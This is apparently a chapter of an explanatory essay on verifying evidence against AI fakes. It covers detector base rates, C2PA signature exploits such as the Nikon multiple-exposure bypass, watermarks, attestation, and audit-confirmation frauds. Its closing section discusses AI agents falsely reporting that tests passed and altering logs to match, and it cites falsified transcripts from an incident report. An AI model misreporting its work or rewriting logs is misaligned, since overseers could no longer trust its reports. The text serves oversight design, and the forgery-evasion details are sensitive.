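Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 damage photographs an insurer receives are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pictures, which is better than any detector averaged in Fu and colleagues' tests. It would still flag 490 genuine pictures and only 190 fakes.

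The detector flags 190 of the 200 fakes. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine photographs, so only 190 of the 680 flagged pictures, or about 28%, are fake. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 19, but the prior odds of a fake are only 2 to 98. An insurer that rejected every flagged claim would turn away more than two honest customers for each dishonest one. It would do better to give only the flagged claims a second check, which would mean checking 680 claims instead of 10,000.

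A pass is much more reassuring if forgers submit the first version they make, since only 10 of the 9,320 pictures that pass are then fake, or about 0.1%. But forgers who can run the same detector can discard every version it flags and submit one that passes. If the detector catches 95% of fakes and each new version has an independent chance of passing, this takes about 20 versions on average, which a generator can make in minutes.

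All 200 fakes then pass, along with 9,310 genuine photographs. Fakes make up 2.1% of the pictures that pass, slightly more than before screening. All 490 flagged pictures are genuine, so the detector now inconveniences only honest customers.

| Share of items that are fake | Flagged items that are fake | Passed items that are fake | Passed items that are fake if forgers revise until they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
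| 2% | 28% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 51.3% |

The first column is usually unknown. In a survey reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), 15 of 931 judges had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. That is 1.6% of judges, but the share of exhibits that are fake could be far from this figure, because each judge hears many cases, unsuspected fakes go unchallenged, and some challenges target genuine recordings.

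The share of fakes in a test also affects a detector's measured accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* includes a dummy detector that labels every item fake. It would be 90% accurate on a collection in which 90% of items were fake, but 2% accurate on the insurer's photographs. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what share of the test items were fake, or how often the product flags genuine ones.

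### A fixed target, and the examiners' reply

The argument about revised fakes applies to any detector that stays the same while forgers can study it. Developers have even used detectors to train image generators. In a generative adversarial network, an early type of image generator, one network makes pictures and another classifies pictures as generated or real. Training continues until the second network does little better than chance. In principle, forgers could train a generator in the same way against any detector they can run.

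*VendorBench-100* cites evidence that small, targeted changes to a picture can defeat detectors that otherwise perform well. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), a law journal article, predicts that making and detecting fake evidence will remain "a cat-and-mouse game".

Developers can respond by retraining their detectors on new fakes, but detectors go out of date when the retraining stops. *Fit for Purpose?* found that government-developed detectors did substantially worse than academic ones on political deepfakes. It suggests that one reason may be the end of the US defence research programme that produced the government detectors, which probably also ended their updates. Developers can also keep a detector secret. This makes it harder for forgers to practise against the detector, but also harder for the other side in court to question its result.

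Forensic examiners have a different reply, which is that they compare the results of several methods instead of relying on a single detector, and a forger who satisfies one method may fail another. Suppose three tests each catch 60% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine items. If their errors are independent, a fake passes all three only 6.4% of the time. However, about 14% of genuine items fail at least one test, so an examiner has to investigate each failure instead of counting flags. She can often do so when the failure is a misplaced shadow or an impossible date, which another expert can check, but a classifier's score may come without a reason.

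How well this works depends on whether the tests are independent. An app can weaken both sensor noise and compression traces just by shrinking a picture and saving it again. If all three tests depended on the same trace, 40% of fakes would still pass. Shadows survive compression much better, so checking them is a useful addition when a picture has any.

Combining people with AI models looks promising because Tan and colleagues found that the errors of people and models were largely uncorrelated, while the four models tended to make the same mistakes. But independent errors help little if either the person or the model rarely catches fakes. On pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a participant caught 48.5% of fakes. Adding an average model would raise this only to about 52%, even if its errors were fully independent.

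In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish whether audio and video are genuine. US federal judges were considering new rules for such evidence at the time. OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, IBTimes UK reported. Both companies make generators and can test detectors on models they have not yet released, so their pessimism deserves some weight. But it concerns only the recording itself, and a court can also question the person who says they made it.

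Examiners have one advantage over forgers. They can retest a file with new methods as they appear, but a forger can't revise it after handing it over. A fake that passes every detector in 2026 may fail one in 2028, much as examination of his ink eventually exposed Hofmann. This only works if the verifier keeps the file exactly as it arrived, because a screenshot or compressed copy may have lost the traces that a later test would rely on.

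## Signed provenance records and watermarks

Examiners look for sensor noise and compression traces, which get into a file by accident, but cameras and generators can also mark files on purpose. A camera can sign its pictures, so that a verifier can see which key signed them and whether anyone has changed them since. This helps to confirm that a picture came from a camera. A generator can hide a watermark in its output for a matching detector to find, which helps to show that a picture came from AI. A watermark of this kind exposed the fake Uber Eats badge.

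### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, so nobody can find a second file with the same hash by trying files one after another. Someone who publishes the hash of a record can't change the record later without others noticing, which is the basis of commitments.

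A hash does not show who made a file, and a forger who alters the file can calculate a new hash. A digital signature solves this problem with two linked numbers, called keys. The signer uses a secret private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this is possible. The public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. To sign a file whose hash is 7, the signer raises 7 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 28. To check the signature, the verifier raises 28 to the third power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, which matches the hash. If someone changes the file so that its hash becomes 8, the check fails because the remainder is still 7.

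The method is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In this example that is easy, because 55 is 5 × 11 and the private key can be calculated from those two factors. Real RSA keys use a number with more than 600 digits, much longer than any such number that has been publicly factored.

The verifier still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. heise's *Photo news* compares this to the lock icon in a web browser, which relies on a certificate to show that the connection leads to the real site. The certificate authority can revoke a certificate, for instance after a thief has copied the private key.

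### One photograph from capture to validation

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed media records, which it calls Content Credentials. The steps below follow version 2.3 of its specification, published in January (C2PA 2026). Version 2.4 has since appeared.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture. One might give the camera's model and location, and another might contain a thumbnail. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, here just "created", and a hash of the picture itself (C2PA, 2025).

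The camera then lists the assertions and a hash of each in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera stores inside the JPEG file.

Each layer protects the one below it. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they update the claim to match, it no longer matches the signature, and they can't make a new one without the private key.

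The camera can also send a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the time. This proves that the signature existed by then, but not when the photographer took the picture. The time on the camera's own clock is another assertion. A timestamp also keeps the record usable after the camera's certificate expires, because it shows that the camera signed while the certificate was valid. A photographer without a connection can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

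Next, the photographer crops and brightens the picture. The edited picture no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of edits and the program's signature. The program keeps the camera's manifest and records the original picture as the "parent" of the new one. If the photographer removes the location to protect somebody, the program has to record the removal in the new claim.

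A newspaper that receives the edited file runs a program called a validator, which starts with the last manifest in the file. The validator checks the signature, tries to trace its certificate to an authority on a trust list, checks the timestamp, and looks for a revocation. It then compares the assertions with their hashes, examines the parent picture's record, and finally calculates the hash of the edited picture. The specification names the possible results.

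| Result | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed manifest | The record follows the rules of the specification |
| Valid manifest | In addition, the signature fits, the signer made it while the certificate was in force, and the validator found no revocation |
| Trusted manifest | In addition, the certificate leads to an authority on the validator's trust list |
| Valid asset | The manifest is valid or trusted, and the parts of the file that it covers have not changed |

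A forger can set up his own certificate authority and issue himself a certificate, so a valid manifest is not necessarily a trusted one. To get onto C2PA's trust list, an authority has to meet published requirements and sign a legal agreement. C2PA also lists products shown to conform to the standard, and a signer's certificate records how secure the product is.

The newspaper still can't check the list of edits unless it also has the original. It knows that the editing program signed the list, but has to trust the program to have recorded everything it did. Apple (2026) similarly criticizes the C2PA approach because someone can compromise any step in the editing chain without a viewer being able to notice.

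### What a valid signature proves

When every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a particular key signed the record and that the covered parts of the file have not changed since. She still doesn't know whether the scene was real, who held the camera, or whether the caption is true. C2PA acknowledges this and describes Content Credentials as a complement to fact-checking and forensic analysis.

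The easiest way to exploit this is to photograph a fake. If somebody displays an AI-generated image of a car accident on a good screen and photographs it, the camera will attach a valid signature to a picture of a screen. Developers raised this objection to Apple's new system within weeks of its launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution includes a check meant to distinguish a real, three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. This should make it harder to fake a photo of a car accident by photographing a screen. The check is little help with receipts, letters and employee badges, which are flat even when they are genuine. It also doesn't help if the forger stages the scene with real objects.

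The words "covered parts" also matter, because the standard lets a signer exclude parts of the file from the hash. Some exclusion is unavoidable, since the camera calculates the hash before it adds the manifest to the same file. But David Buchanan, a security researcher, used the exclusions to make a picture that shows the winning lottery numbers of August 28, 2026, with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan (2026) points out in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that the timestamp authority worked as intended. It correctly confirmed when the signature was made, but the signature did not cover everything a viewer would see.

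### The pug in the aeroplane

Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025. About a week later, Nikon Rumors published a report by a reader, Adam Horshack, who had found a way around them (*Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, 2025).

The Nikon Z6 III has a multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture, and the first shot can be a file already on the memory card. Horshack made that file with a Z6 III that did not have C2PA signatures. He then moved the card to a Z6 III that did, and took the second shot with the lens cap on. The camera blended the old file with a black frame and signed the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the signed picture passed the public verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry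 group that promotes the standard.

Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so it had none of the flaws that a photograph of a screen might show.

Nikon suspended the service that issued the certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that this only stopped new users from installing them. Nikon later announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Revocation only works if validators check for it, and heise reported that some other verification sites still accepted the fakes.

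The camera recorded the wrong origin for the pixels and signed that record, so the forgery required neither broken cryptography nor a stolen key. Suppose that 1 genuine picture in 100 carries a valid Nikon signature, compared with 1 fake in 100,000. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of authenticity. If news of the flaw raises the share among fakes to 1 in 1,000, the ratio drops to 10, although the cryptography is as sound as before. Revocation then invalidates honest photographers' signatures too, because a validator can't distinguish them from the forged ones.

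A thief who copies a private key can sign anything in its owner's name, so manufacturers keep keys in chips designed not to reveal them. Protecting the key may not be enough. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* showed that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign AI-generated images as photographs without extracting the key. He demonstrated this on Google's Pixel Camera app, which had the highest security rating C2PA had defined. He also uploaded a forged video to YouTube, which labelled it "captured with a camera". The label disappeared the same day, and Buchanan presumes that Google removed it by hand.

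### Missing credentials

A genuine photograph can also lack a valid signature. A platform that deletes an upload's metadata usually deletes the manifest too, and a screenshot of the photograph has no manifest. If the platform compresses the picture but keeps the manifest, the hash in the manifest no longer matches the picture.

C2PA's remedy is a hidden watermark in the picture that refers to a stored copy of the manifest. Slides by C2PA (2024) show a web browser detecting the watermark and recovering the manifest from the cloud. This works only if someone stored the manifest and the watermark survived. Since the compressed copy still fails the hash check, the verifier also has to compare it with the thumbnail or the original to see whether anything important has changed.

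A missing signature is therefore very weak evidence of forgery. In the invented Nikon example, 99% of genuine pictures and nearly 100% of fakes have no signature, so the likelihood ratio of genuine to fake for an unsigned picture is about 0.99. If nearly every honest photographer used signatures and platforms preserved them, a missing signature would be suspicious, as an unlabelled box is in Grossman's model.

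### Cameras and phones in 2026

Camera makers are now offering signatures to more people. On December 2, 2026, Sony opened its Camera Verify service to photographers, who can use it to share the results of an authenticity check as a web report (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). The service works only for still pictures. The C2PA standard covers more, and C2PA says that version 2.3 added live video and plain text documents. For instance, a bank could sign its PDF statements, and a loan officer could check the signature instead of examining the fonts.

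Apple built its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, announced in September 2026. In an optional mode called Reference Image, the camera's sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives it. If the photographer wants to share a verified version, the phone uploads this "digital negative" to Apple's cloud. Software there, which outside experts can examine, turns it into a viewable picture, and Apple signs the result. Signing at the sensor should prevent a trick like Horshack's, since an old file on a memory card does not come from the sensor.

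Apple also sets an earliest and a latest possible capture time. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the negative, which shows that the photograph was taken after that timestamp. A second timestamp, collected after capture, shows that the photograph already existed by then. C2PA's ordinary timestamp sets only the latest possible time.

If someone produces a fraudulent reference image, Apple can revoke that image alone or everything from the same sensor, according to passages from Apple's paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Nikon had to revoke all its users' certificates.

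Signatures can put honest sources at risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her distributors require software that writes Content Credentials, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the credentials include those details, they could expose her. Some sources who face that risk will send an unsigned file or nothing at all.

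Apple tries to avoid this by signing every reference image itself, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

Yet some honest sources badly need signatures. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and a partner organisation began building tools for verifiable photographs and videos about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. A photograph of an atrocity is weak evidence if the people it implicates can call it AI-generated and viewers can't check. A signature from a well-secured camera can't rule out a staged scene, but it still helps the witness, because critics have fewer explanations left and must argue for one of them.

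### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of a file's metadata. A language model, for example, writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing from several good candidates. In a simple design, a secret key divides the candidates into two halves, differently at each position, and the model picks more often from one half. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves.

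In a 200-word passage that a person wrote without the key, about 100 words should be favoured by chance, like heads in 200 coin tosses. If a generator chooses a favoured word 75% of the time, a passage of the same length will have about 150. A detector that requires at least 130 favoured words will flag about 1 unmarked passage in 75,000 and miss fewer than 1 marked passage in 1,000.

Watermarks are much harder to detect in short passages. In a 40-word passage, the detector must require at least 34 favoured words to keep false alarms as rare as in longer passages, and it then detects only about one marked passage in ten. Detection is also harder when the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of dates.

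*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image watermark in Google's SynthID family. Image watermarks of this general type use two neural networks that developers train together. One changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the other learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Developers crop and compress the marked images during training so that the second network learns to detect the watermark after ordinary handling.

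The false alarm rate of such a network is harder to calculate than in the coin example, so developers have to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester must check about 30,000 unmarked pictures and get no false alarms.

### Finding a mark and finding none

A detector recognises only the watermark it was built for, and other generators may use a different one or none. How much this limits a verifier depends on how many fakes come from generators that use that watermark. In the invented example below, the detector recognises 95% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unmarked ones.

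| Share of fakes from generators with this watermark | Finding the mark multiplies the odds that AI made the picture by | Finding no mark multiplies the odds that AI did not make it by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,550 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 475 | 1.05 |

In every row, finding the mark is strong evidence of AI origin. Its absence is only moderate evidence against AI origin when most fakes carry the mark, and almost worthless when few do. A deliberate forger probably belongs in the bottom row, since he can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. The Reddit poster either did not know about SynthID or did not expect a reporter to check for it. People can also remove or imitate watermarks, so both results are less reliable when someone is determined to fool the test.

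AI origin also doesn't make an item false. A genuine holiday picture may carry a watermark because somebody used a generator to remove a stranger from the background. Anthropic introduced a watermark for text in 2026 because of new European rules. Masnick similarly objects that it puts people who use AI for legitimate reasons, such as those writing in a second language and some disabled people, in the same category as people who use it to deceive. A verifier who finds a watermark should therefore ask what the AI did and whether the claim depends on that part of the item, as it clearly did with the fake badge.

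### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

How much AI output carries a mark depends partly on the law. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market (providers) and for those who use the systems professionally (deployers).

Most of the duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU had meanwhile amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which gave providers of existing systems more time to mark their output. This grace period covered only systems on the market before August 2, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

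| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated output so that machines can detect it | Providers of systems that entered the market on or after August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| The same | Providers of systems that were already on the market | December 2, 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text about matters of public interest | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |

There are exceptions. For example, providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing, and publishers do not have to label AI text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

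On June 10, 2026, the EU published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the mandatory duties in Article 50 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has since been formally found adequate. Only some of its measures are mandatory for companies that sign it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones.

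These rules should make watermarks more useful against casual fakes, because many people use whatever popular generator is at hand. They will do less against determined forgers. Someone who makes a hoax in his spare time may not count as a deployer, so he may have no duty to label it. He can also run an openly available model on his own computer and switch off any marking that is a separate step from generating the picture. If most lawful generators add marks, some viewers may treat unmarked pictures as genuine, which would help forgers who avoid marking.

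### Signing which code ran

Hardware attestation uses signatures to identify the software a computer is running. A chip in the computer holds a private key, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it and stores the hashes where later programs can't change them. A verifier sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that the computer can't reuse an earlier answer. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the programs she expects.

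Apple uses this method in the cloud that develops its reference images. In its 2024 announcement, Apple said that a user's device checks the servers' identity and configuration before sending them a request, and that independent experts can inspect the code.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip reported those hashes. It doesn't show that the code is free of errors, that nobody took control of the computer through a flaw after it started, or that the code received true information. Similarly, a camera's signature doesn't show whether the lens was pointing at a street or a screen.

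An AI company could use attestation to show an overseer which model and which logging program ran on its servers. This would rule out some deceptions, such as testing a well-behaved model and then running another. But if an agent falsely reports that a test passed, attestation confirms only that the right program logged the report. To find out whether the test passed, the overseer needs the result from a system that the agent can't write to.

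## Records fetched from a source the claimant does not control

A company that says it has €100 million in a bank can give its auditor a letter from the bank, or the auditor can write to the bank and ask. The bank's reply to the auditor is better evidence, even if the two letters look identical. A company without the money can forge a letter by itself, but to get a false reply to the auditor's request, it has to divert the request or find a helper at the bank.

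Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a company's money exists. If the company is honest, a bank letter confirming the money arrives 95% of the time, whether the company hands it over or the bank sends it directly to the auditor. If a dishonest company can produce a convincing letter 90% of the time, a letter it hands over has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and the auditor's belief rises to 90.5%. If it can arrange a false reply from the bank only 2% of the time, a reply has a ratio of 47.5, and belief rises to 99.8%. AI generators make letters easier to forge, but they don't give the company control over what the bank sends.

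### An audit confirmation, step by step

Auditors call such an inquiry a confirmation. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules. It replaced its old standard partly to reflect changes in how people communicate (PCAOB, 2023). The new standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

The auditor, not the company, selects the balances to confirm. She then chooses someone who knows the facts, checks that the address is right, and considers whether that person has any reason to give a false answer.

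The auditor's form can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or it can leave a blank for the bank to fill in. PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but fewer replies, because they take more work. In an invented example, a clerk signs a form with a false balance 5% of the time without looking it up, but writes the same false figure on a blank form only 0.1% of the time. If true balances bring matching replies 90% of the time on the first form and 70% on the blank one, a matching reply has a likelihood ratio of 18 on the first form and 700 on the blank one. A third kind of form asks for a reply only if the bank disagrees. No reply could then mean that the bank agrees or that nobody opened the request, so under the standard, such forms are not sufficient on their own.

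The auditor must send the request directly to the bank and receive the answer directly from it. She may use an electronic service, but not if the company can override the service's protections against interception.

When the bank's reply arrives, the auditor looks for signs that somebody has intercepted or altered it, such as a different address, a missing signature, or no trace of her original request. If the bank replies to the company instead, she has to ask the bank to send the reply again, directly to her. A reply given only by telephone counts as no response.

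If the auditor gets no reliable answer, she needs other evidence, such as a view of the account on the bank's own secure website. Under the standard, she can also use this direct access instead of a confirmation when checking cash. A printout of the same page from the company would not be enough, because the company could have altered it.

### Parmalat's account in New York

The Italian food company Parmalat's Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, supposedly held €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002, but neither the account nor the assets existed. According to a complaint by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Bonlat's auditors certified its financial statements based on a forged confirmation.

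The forged document was dated March 6, 2003. According to Parmalat's account, reported in *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, the auditor, Grant Thornton, asked the bank for information on December 17. The bank replied the same day that it had no account in Bonlat's name and that the document was not authentic.

The bank needed at most a few hours to answer a question about nearly €4 billion. Parmalat had continued to raise money in the nine months before that answer. According to the SEC's complaint (2003), the company offered debt securities to American investors from August to November.

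### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, kept much of its customers' money at a branch of US Bank in Iowa. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, later admitted that he had been stealing from customers since the early 1990s. He deceived the two outsiders who checked the bank balance by post.

One was the firm's accountant. According to the CFTC (2013), the federal regulator of futures trading, she let Peregrine's staff prepare the request and choose where to send it. She posted the form, in an envelope they gave her, to a box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He signed it in the name of a bank employee and returned it. The CFTC later barred her for life from practising before it.

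The other was the National Futures Association (NFA), which regulates the industry's firms. Its president told the US Senate that the NFA had posted its requests to a box number on what appeared to be a letter from the bank (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). Banks often use such boxes for confirmation requests, so the address did not look strange. But the letter was forged, so although the NFA posted the requests itself, as a careful verifier should, it sent them to an address that came from the claimant.

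Wasendorf was behind both the accountant's confirmation and the NFA's, so their agreement was not corroboration. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013), Peregrine's records in March 2011 gave a balance of about $218 million in an account that held less than $10 million.

In June 2012 the NFA told Peregrine it was switching to electronic confirmations, which needed the firm's permission. Wasendorf had the authorisation form for a week before he gave his consent on July 8. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note in which he admitted the fraud. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the telephone. The manager said the account held about $5 million, while Peregrine's records showed about $225 million.

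The firm's own staff arranged the telephone call, so an answer that the money was there would have been poor evidence. Nobody at Peregrine had a reason to fake a balance that would ruin the firm, so the call was good evidence that the money was missing. A verifier therefore needs to worry most about whether the claimant has tampered with the channel when the answer is the one the claimant wants.

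The bank may have told the NFA the truth a year earlier. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a press report, based on one unnamed source, that the NFA received a reply in early 2011 showing a balance of less than $10 million. A few days later, the NFA supposedly received a fax showing more than $200 million, sent from a number that investigators linked to Wasendorf. This account is uncertain because Roth's testimony mentions only the inflated confirmations.

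After the fraud, the NFA and the exchange operator CME agreed to confirm every customer account at the firms they supervised, and proposed a rule to give regulators view-only access to the balances. The rule would let regulators check an account on any day without sending the firm or the bank a request that a forger could divert.

### Wirecard's trustee

The German payments company Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. In some countries where it had no licence, it said that partner companies processed payments for it. It also claimed that a trustee held large sums in escrow as security for those partners. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020, that €1.9 billion of this money was missing.

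The trustee for most of that time was Citadelle, a small but real company in Singapore. Its director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters between 2016 and 2018 falsely stating that it held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026 (Singapore Police Force, *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts*, 2026). James O'Sullivan, a businessman who had instigated five of the letters, received six and a half years. Both said they would appeal.

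Wirecard's auditor, EY, came close to discovering the problem in 2016, when Citadelle's reply to a request for confirmation did not match Wirecard's figures. When EY asked about the mismatch, Wirecard's head of accounting said that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow, according to The Irish Times (2023). Citadelle emailed Wirecard the same day to say that it held the full €150 million. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive, later told a Munich court that he had made fake confirmations in Citadelle's name in other years.

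When a source gives two contradictory answers, the later one does not simply cancel the earlier. The claimant had predicted that Citadelle would issue a correction and then received one, so the natural next step was to ask somebody else, such as OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

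Another accounting firm, KPMG, looked for evidence from the banks in a special investigation that began in late 2019. According to KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020), the only evidence for about €1 billion in payments to the trust accounts was confirmations from the trustee, Citadelle. KPMG got no bank statements, and Citadelle had ended its relationship with Wirecard and stopped answering its inquiries. Wirecard also had no evidence that anyone had assessed Citadelle's reliability before trusting it with the money.

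By then Wirecard said that a new trustee held the money at other banks. Two of these banks had apparently confirmed the balances to EY in March 2020, but KPMG did not accept this as conclusive. It wanted answers from the neutral offices that handle such inquiries at each bank, because a letter from one employee is weaker evidence than a reply from the department that keeps the records.

In early 2020, EY learned that the accounts had supposedly moved from Singapore to the Philippines. According to The National, it asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million in four parts, but Wirecard kept postponing the payments. A transfer is harder to fake than a statement because only someone who has the money can move it. EY then interviewed senior managers at the banks, who called the certificates "spurious".

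NZ Herald reports that Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's investigation, told German MPs his team's work was "not rocket science". Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on listed audit clients for two years. EY dropped its appeal in 2024 but said it disagreed with some of the findings, according to The Irish Times (2024). The criminal trial in Munich has lasted four years, and inFranken.de's *Wirecard* reports that the court plans to give its verdict on January 14.

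| Company | Why the false answer looked independent | What the bank said when somebody reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Parmalat | It carried the name of Bank of America | Bonlat had no account there |
| Peregrine | The verifiers had posted the requests themselves | The account held about $5 million, not $225 million |
| Wirecard | A real trustee had signed letters | OCBC had never held the escrow account, and bank managers in the Philippines called later certificates spurious |

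### What makes a record independent

The audit cases suggest four conditions for calling a record independent of the claimant.

The record should be older than the dispute, since nobody could then have made it to answer the verifier's question. Wirecard first told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its meetings with partners in 2016 and 2017. Minutes for those years then reached KPMG through EY on April 23, 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report. Their late appearance makes them much weaker evidence than minutes found in a partner's files at the start would have been, though it does not prove that anyone invented them. This condition fails against people who plan ahead, as John Drewe did when he planted his archive records before any buyer asked about the paintings.

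Whoever keeps the record should have no stake in the claim. Contacting Citadelle directly would not have helped EY, because its director, Shanmugaratnam, was part of the deception. A careless record keeper can do similar damage without joining a fraud. Shanmugaratnam's brother, the director of another Singapore company, went to prison for four weeks for signing letters to Wirecard without reasonable diligence (Singapore Police Force, *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, 2024). The usual remedy is to check further along the chain, from the trustee to the bank where the trustee is supposed to keep the money, until a false answer would require the help of someone with much to lose and little to gain.

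The verifier should also find the channel without the claimant's help. In 2012 this meant not taking a box number from a forged letter. Now a claimant can have AI build a fake bank website in an afternoon, with staff profiles, a telephone number and a voice system to answer it. A verifier who searches for the bank, or asks an AI assistant for its number, may get the fake site's details and think she found them independently. It is safer to use contact details from a list the claimant could not have written, such as a financial regulator's register of licensed banks.

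An entry in an ordinary company register is much less reassuring, since it may show only that somebody paid a fee. KPMG found Wirecard's partners in the registers of their countries and saw audited accounts for some of them, but could not establish that the business they reported was real. A company invented by AI may have every document a company should have. Ten years of tax payments, former employees and customers who remember the company are harder to acquire, although a forger can buy an old dormant company with some of that history.

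Finally, a fetched record is more reliable evidence if the claimant doesn't know everything it contains, or that it exists. Drewe did not know about the library's second catalogue, and someone who intercepts a blank form has to guess what the bank's records show. Routine checks lose this advantage over time. Wasendorf had answered the same kind of postal request for years, and the NFA's new method was a problem for him because he did not control it. A claimant with an accomplice at the bank can also tell the accomplice what to write.

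Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. Suppose a dishonest claimant can divert the auditor's request 5% of the time and corrupt the person who answers another 3% of the time. If honest claimants get a matching answer 95% of the time, a matching answer has a likelihood ratio of about 12. A perfectly secure channel would raise this only to about 32, because the claimant could still corrupt the person who answers. Similarly, a bank's digital signature on its reply would have stopped Wasendorf from impersonating the bank, but it would not have stopped Shanmugaratnam, who could have signed his letters with a valid key.

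Banks and employers usually need the claimant's permission to disclose anything, and honest people may refuse. A refusal is evidence of deception only where nearly all honest claimants give permission, as futures brokers do when their regulator asks for a balance.

### An agent's report and the system's log

An AI agent that finishes a task usually writes a summary of what it did. This summary is like a letter that the company hands to its auditor, since the claimant both writes and delivers it. A computer system's log automatically records events such as commands, file changes and payments as they happen. If the agent can't alter the log and the overseer reads it directly, the log is more like a reply from the bank.

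Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports success on all of those and on half of its failures. A report of success then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the overseer's belief that the task succeeded from 80% to 89%. If a separate test server records a pass for 99% of successes and only 2% of failures, a recorded pass has a likelihood ratio of 49.5 and would raise that belief from 80% to 99.5% on its own.

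Suppose instead that the agent can write to the log and changes it to match whenever it makes a false report. Every report of success then comes with a matching log, so a reader who has seen the report learns nothing more from the log. The falsified transcripts in METR's *Hugging Face incident report* show that this is a real risk.

Some records that overseers call logs are therefore much better than others.

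| Record | Who can change it | What it can show |
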